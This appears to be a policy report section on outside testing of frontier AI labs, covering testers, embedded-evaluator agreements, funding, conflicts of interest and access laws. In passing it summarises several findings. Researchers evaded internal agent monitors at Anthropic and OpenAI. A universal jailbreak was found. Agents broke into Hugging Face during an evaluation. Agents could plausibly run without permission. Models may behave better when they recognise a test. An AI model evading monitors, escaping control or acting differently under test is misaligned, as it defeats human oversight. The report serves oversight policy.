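Of all the AI evidence, the letter comes closest to a lab advising the government about its own product. The first explanation favored the company, and a legislator who acted on it might have looked for better security settings and ignored the models' behavior. But this is one letter, written soon after the events, and people often revise early explanations for innocent reasons.

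Outside review helped expose a gap in the same investigation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records but missed some in which the models also had internet access. It found these in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe. Anthropic reported the missed records itself, but it might not have noticed them if it hadn't been preparing to show its work to METR.

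### Who chooses the outside assessor

Labs can still influence an outside assessment by choosing who does it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The release came about a month after AISI published its first report on Mythos 5. This shows that Anthropic could choose whether to submit the model, though the timing doesn't prove that it was avoiding a critic.

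METR assessed the new model's research abilities before release, under an unpaid agreement. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic's cooperation. Critics also point to personal connections. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of METR's people from reviewing Anthropic.

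METR made criticisms in October and November despite these ties, but we can't tell from this whether it would have been harsher without them. Comparing a lab's conclusions with METR's could therefore underestimate the lab's bias. The Army could avoid much of this problem by choosing and paying its own assessors, if it could find people who knew enough to do the work.

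## Whether enough expertise exists outside the labs

Several government bodies and independent groups already test frontier models, and they have found problems that the labs had missed or left unfixed. But there are few such testers, and they can study an unreleased model only as far as its developer allows.

### The main outside testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, started with a small budget. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, a small fraction of what the proposed CAISI+ would cost each year. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them. It does need a lab's agreement to test an unreleased model on the lab's own servers.

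CAISI has also had trouble settling on a leader. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, then changed its mind during onboarding, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The department then reportedly chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

AISI, the UK institute, started with more money than CAISI. Its predecessor received £100 million in 2023. Both bodies' figures are too old to show what they can spend now. AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 are better evidence of what it can do. In six hours, its experts found a "universal jailbreak," a way around the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI lacked the access to test the final version properly, as Transformer reported.

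The US national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and some of their staff know nuclear secrets that an AI company can't freely use. In 2025 the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories helped Anthropic develop a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, a subject the government knew more about than the company did. But general testing of commercial models would be new work for the national laboratories.

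METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, lists 25 technical staff on its website, not counting its leaders. It sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work for 2026 (METR, 2025). New PhDs can earn $400,000 at AI companies, and at that rate $5 million would pay for 12 researchers and leave little for anything else.

METR has still produced one of the broadest outside reviews of the labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission on a small scale. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also concluded that the agents could not hide a large operation from a company actively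 looking for one.

| Tester | Main source of money | Access to unreleased models | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government | By agreement with the lab | DeepSeek evaluation |
| AISI | UK government | By agreement with the lab | GPT-5.5 safeguard tests |
| National laboratories | US government | By agreement, for particular projects | Nuclear safeguards with Anthropic |
| METR | Donations | By agreement with the lab | Review of risks at four companies |

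Two smaller specialist organizations add to the pool of outside experts. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with earlier models and pre-release versions, according to its *Scheming research*. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies model behavior and builds tools for other testers.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

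Outside testers used to see models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Labs also use models internally long before selling them, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

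Work inside the labs has supported this argument. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR judged that current models, whose reasoning Anthropic can read, would find this very hard.

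At OpenAI, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on a similar exercise. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They also found that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

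A few capable outsiders can learn something useful within weeks, even about systems they didn't build. They would learn much less if they could use only the public product.

### The access agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

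Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms appear in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

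Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and could remove any non-public information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see how much was missing, though they couldn't judge the missing evidence for themselves.

OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, are narrower.

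| Outside group | Job at OpenAI | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model at different stages, with training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
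| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training | The internal workings of models |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

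According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions from the rest of Transluce's report. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

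OpenAI can ask for delays too. The principles it published in September call for time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit. But an agency choosing a model during the delay wouldn't know about the problem unless the assessor could warn it privately.

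Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

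The restriction on conversations could matter a good deal. In the drone example, the Army needed someone to mention camouflage netting. A tester allowed to speak only to approved staff is less likely to meet the engineer who worries about a similar problem, and that engineer may be less willing to talk if company representatives are present.

### Who pays, and what happens if a lab withdraws

The nonprofits mostly avoid taking the labs' money. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens," meaning free use of their models.

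Goodfire is a company that will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Had the sale gone through, Goodfire would have been assessing its parent company, much as TASC's engineers advised on programs that their owner, Northrop Grumman, wanted to build.

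If a lab withdrew consent, the outside groups would have to stop their work inside it. They could still test public models and publish whatever their agreements allowed, but they would lose the training records, unreleased models and conversations that make the new arrangements useful. Gyges argues that METR has this problem at Anthropic, because the company can revoke any authority METR has there. Governments have the same problem when access is voluntary, as AISI found when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it.

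### People, computing power and access

The government's lack of expertise is at least three separate problems, and an agency could solve one without solving the others.

| What is scarce | What a conflict rule could do | What money could do | What legal powers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Move some of them to independent employers | Recruit and train more, over several years | Create steady demand for their work |
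| Computing power | Very little | Buy or rent most of what testers need | Very little |
| Models and internal data | Very little by itself | Give a buyer bargaining power | Require access even when the government isn't buying |

If the government wanted a permanent team of six at each of the four labs with 2025 Pentagon awards, it would need 24 people, almost as many as METR's entire listed technical staff. Higher pay could attract more people, but some would come from CAISI, AISI or the nonprofits, which would then be short of staff themselves.

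A conflict rule can't create experts outside the labs, and no lab has an advisory unit to sell, as Northrop and Lockheed sold theirs. A rule that also excluded everyone who had recently worked at a lab could make the shortage worse.

Hiring more people won't be enough to answer some questions, because nobody has a reliable method. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). The labs don't have settled methods either, so their advantage on this question may come more from access to information than from knowing how to measure the risk.

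Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). A repeatable test would let a second team check the first team's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Testing the drone is easier than measuring loss of control. The Army needs people who understand sensors, statistics and combat conditions, and many of them don't need to be frontier AI researchers. A few AI specialists could help them look for hidden weaknesses. So the shortage of experts is a weaker excuse for letting a lab run an ordinary product test than for letting it help judge the risks of a new frontier model.

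The shortage of computing power is the easiest to fix, because a government agency could afford the few hundred chips that testing needs. But more chips won't help if a lab won't provide the model to run on them.

Free tokens give an evaluator both a subsidy and access to a lab's models, which makes the two harder to tell apart. An evaluator with enough money could pay to use a public model, but only the lab could provide an unreleased one. Replacing free tokens with a government grant would therefore end the lab's subsidy but leave the evaluator dependent on the lab for access to unreleased models.

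**Access to models and internal data** is the tightest limit on the testers that already exist. AISI couldn't test some of GPT-5.5's safeguards because it lacked access to them, and more experts or chips would not have changed that.

An agency that is buying a model can require access in the contract, as the Air Force did with its enabling clauses for missile builders. But this works only if the agency is willing to turn down a lab that refuses, which is harder if that lab's model is much better than the rest.

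### Laws that could require access

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed broader powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier labs. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

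Compulsory testing would fix AISI's problem with Mythos 5.1, because a lab could no longer skip a tester it didn't want. To fix the problem with GPT-5.5 as well, the law would have to cover the final safeguards and give testers time to check them after any late changes. Evaluators inside the labs would also need the right to see records and talk privately with staff. Otherwise a lab could comply by letting them in but giving them very little information.

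Amodei's proposals are advice from a company with a stake in the rules. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large labs could probably afford compulsory tests more easily than new competitors. But the plan would also expose Anthropic to delays and to inspectors it couldn't send away, so self-interest doesn't fully explain it.

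States have moved faster than Congress. Illinois enacted the first state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. These requirements give outsiders more information but don't put an independent tester inside the company.

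Even an audit may not show a buyer whether a model works for its purpose. Under an Illinois bill pending in April, auditors would have checked whether companies followed their own safety policies, according to Transformer. A lab could pass such an audit with a weak policy, or follow a good policy and still sell the Army a model that fails to detect vehicles in smoke.

Audits required by law will also need the same small group of experts. If every audit took six people four months, as Apollo's pilot does, auditing five developers would take 10 person-years of work each year. A growing profession could manage that, but it equals 40 percent of the time of METR's listed technical staff. And if a law lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, the auditors will have much the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old system.

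Export controls already give the federal government a strong but blunt power over releases, while the voluntary framework of June 2026 depends on labs cooperating with testing. An official who can stop a release but can't require a lab to share its records might have to rely on the lab's own account of the danger.

### How independent the outsiders are

An outside tester who takes no money from a lab can still depend on the lab in other ways. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, and the Commerce Department's first reported choice to run CAISI had worked at two labs. This experience is valuable, partly because former employees know which records to ask for. But they may have friends at the lab or hope to return to a much better-paid job there.

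The evaluators have rules for some of these conflicts. METR can't accept donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction, and it promises to disclose any unresolved conflicts in its reports. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. It has also negotiated a right to complain directly to the OpenAI board's safety committee, although OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

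The labs have also set conditions. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols. Both are sensible, but a lab shouldn't decide whether its own assessor is independent. A government buyer could set its own rules, such as requiring testers to sell their shares and wait a year before joining a lab they had assessed, though it would probably have to pay them more in return.

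Gyges points out that financial auditors would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Applying such rules to AI testers would remove some sources of bias, but AI testing has a far smaller workforce than accounting. A sensible compromise would be to keep people with close personal ties off the affected assessment and require disclosure of weaker ties.

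A tester can also have a product to sell. Apollo's website advertises Watcher, a monitoring product, so Apollo could benefit if more companies worried about their AI agents. This conflict is much smaller than a lab's when it judges its own model, and it would tend to make Apollo too critical rather than too lenient. An agency should still ask about it before hiring Apollo to advise on which monitoring software to buy.

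The outside groups aren't fully independent of one another either. AISI is one of METR's funders and partners, and METR, Apollo and AISI all rely on some of the same labs for access. If the Army asked two of them about the drone model and they agreed, that would be reassuring, but less so if both had worked from the same records chosen by the lab.
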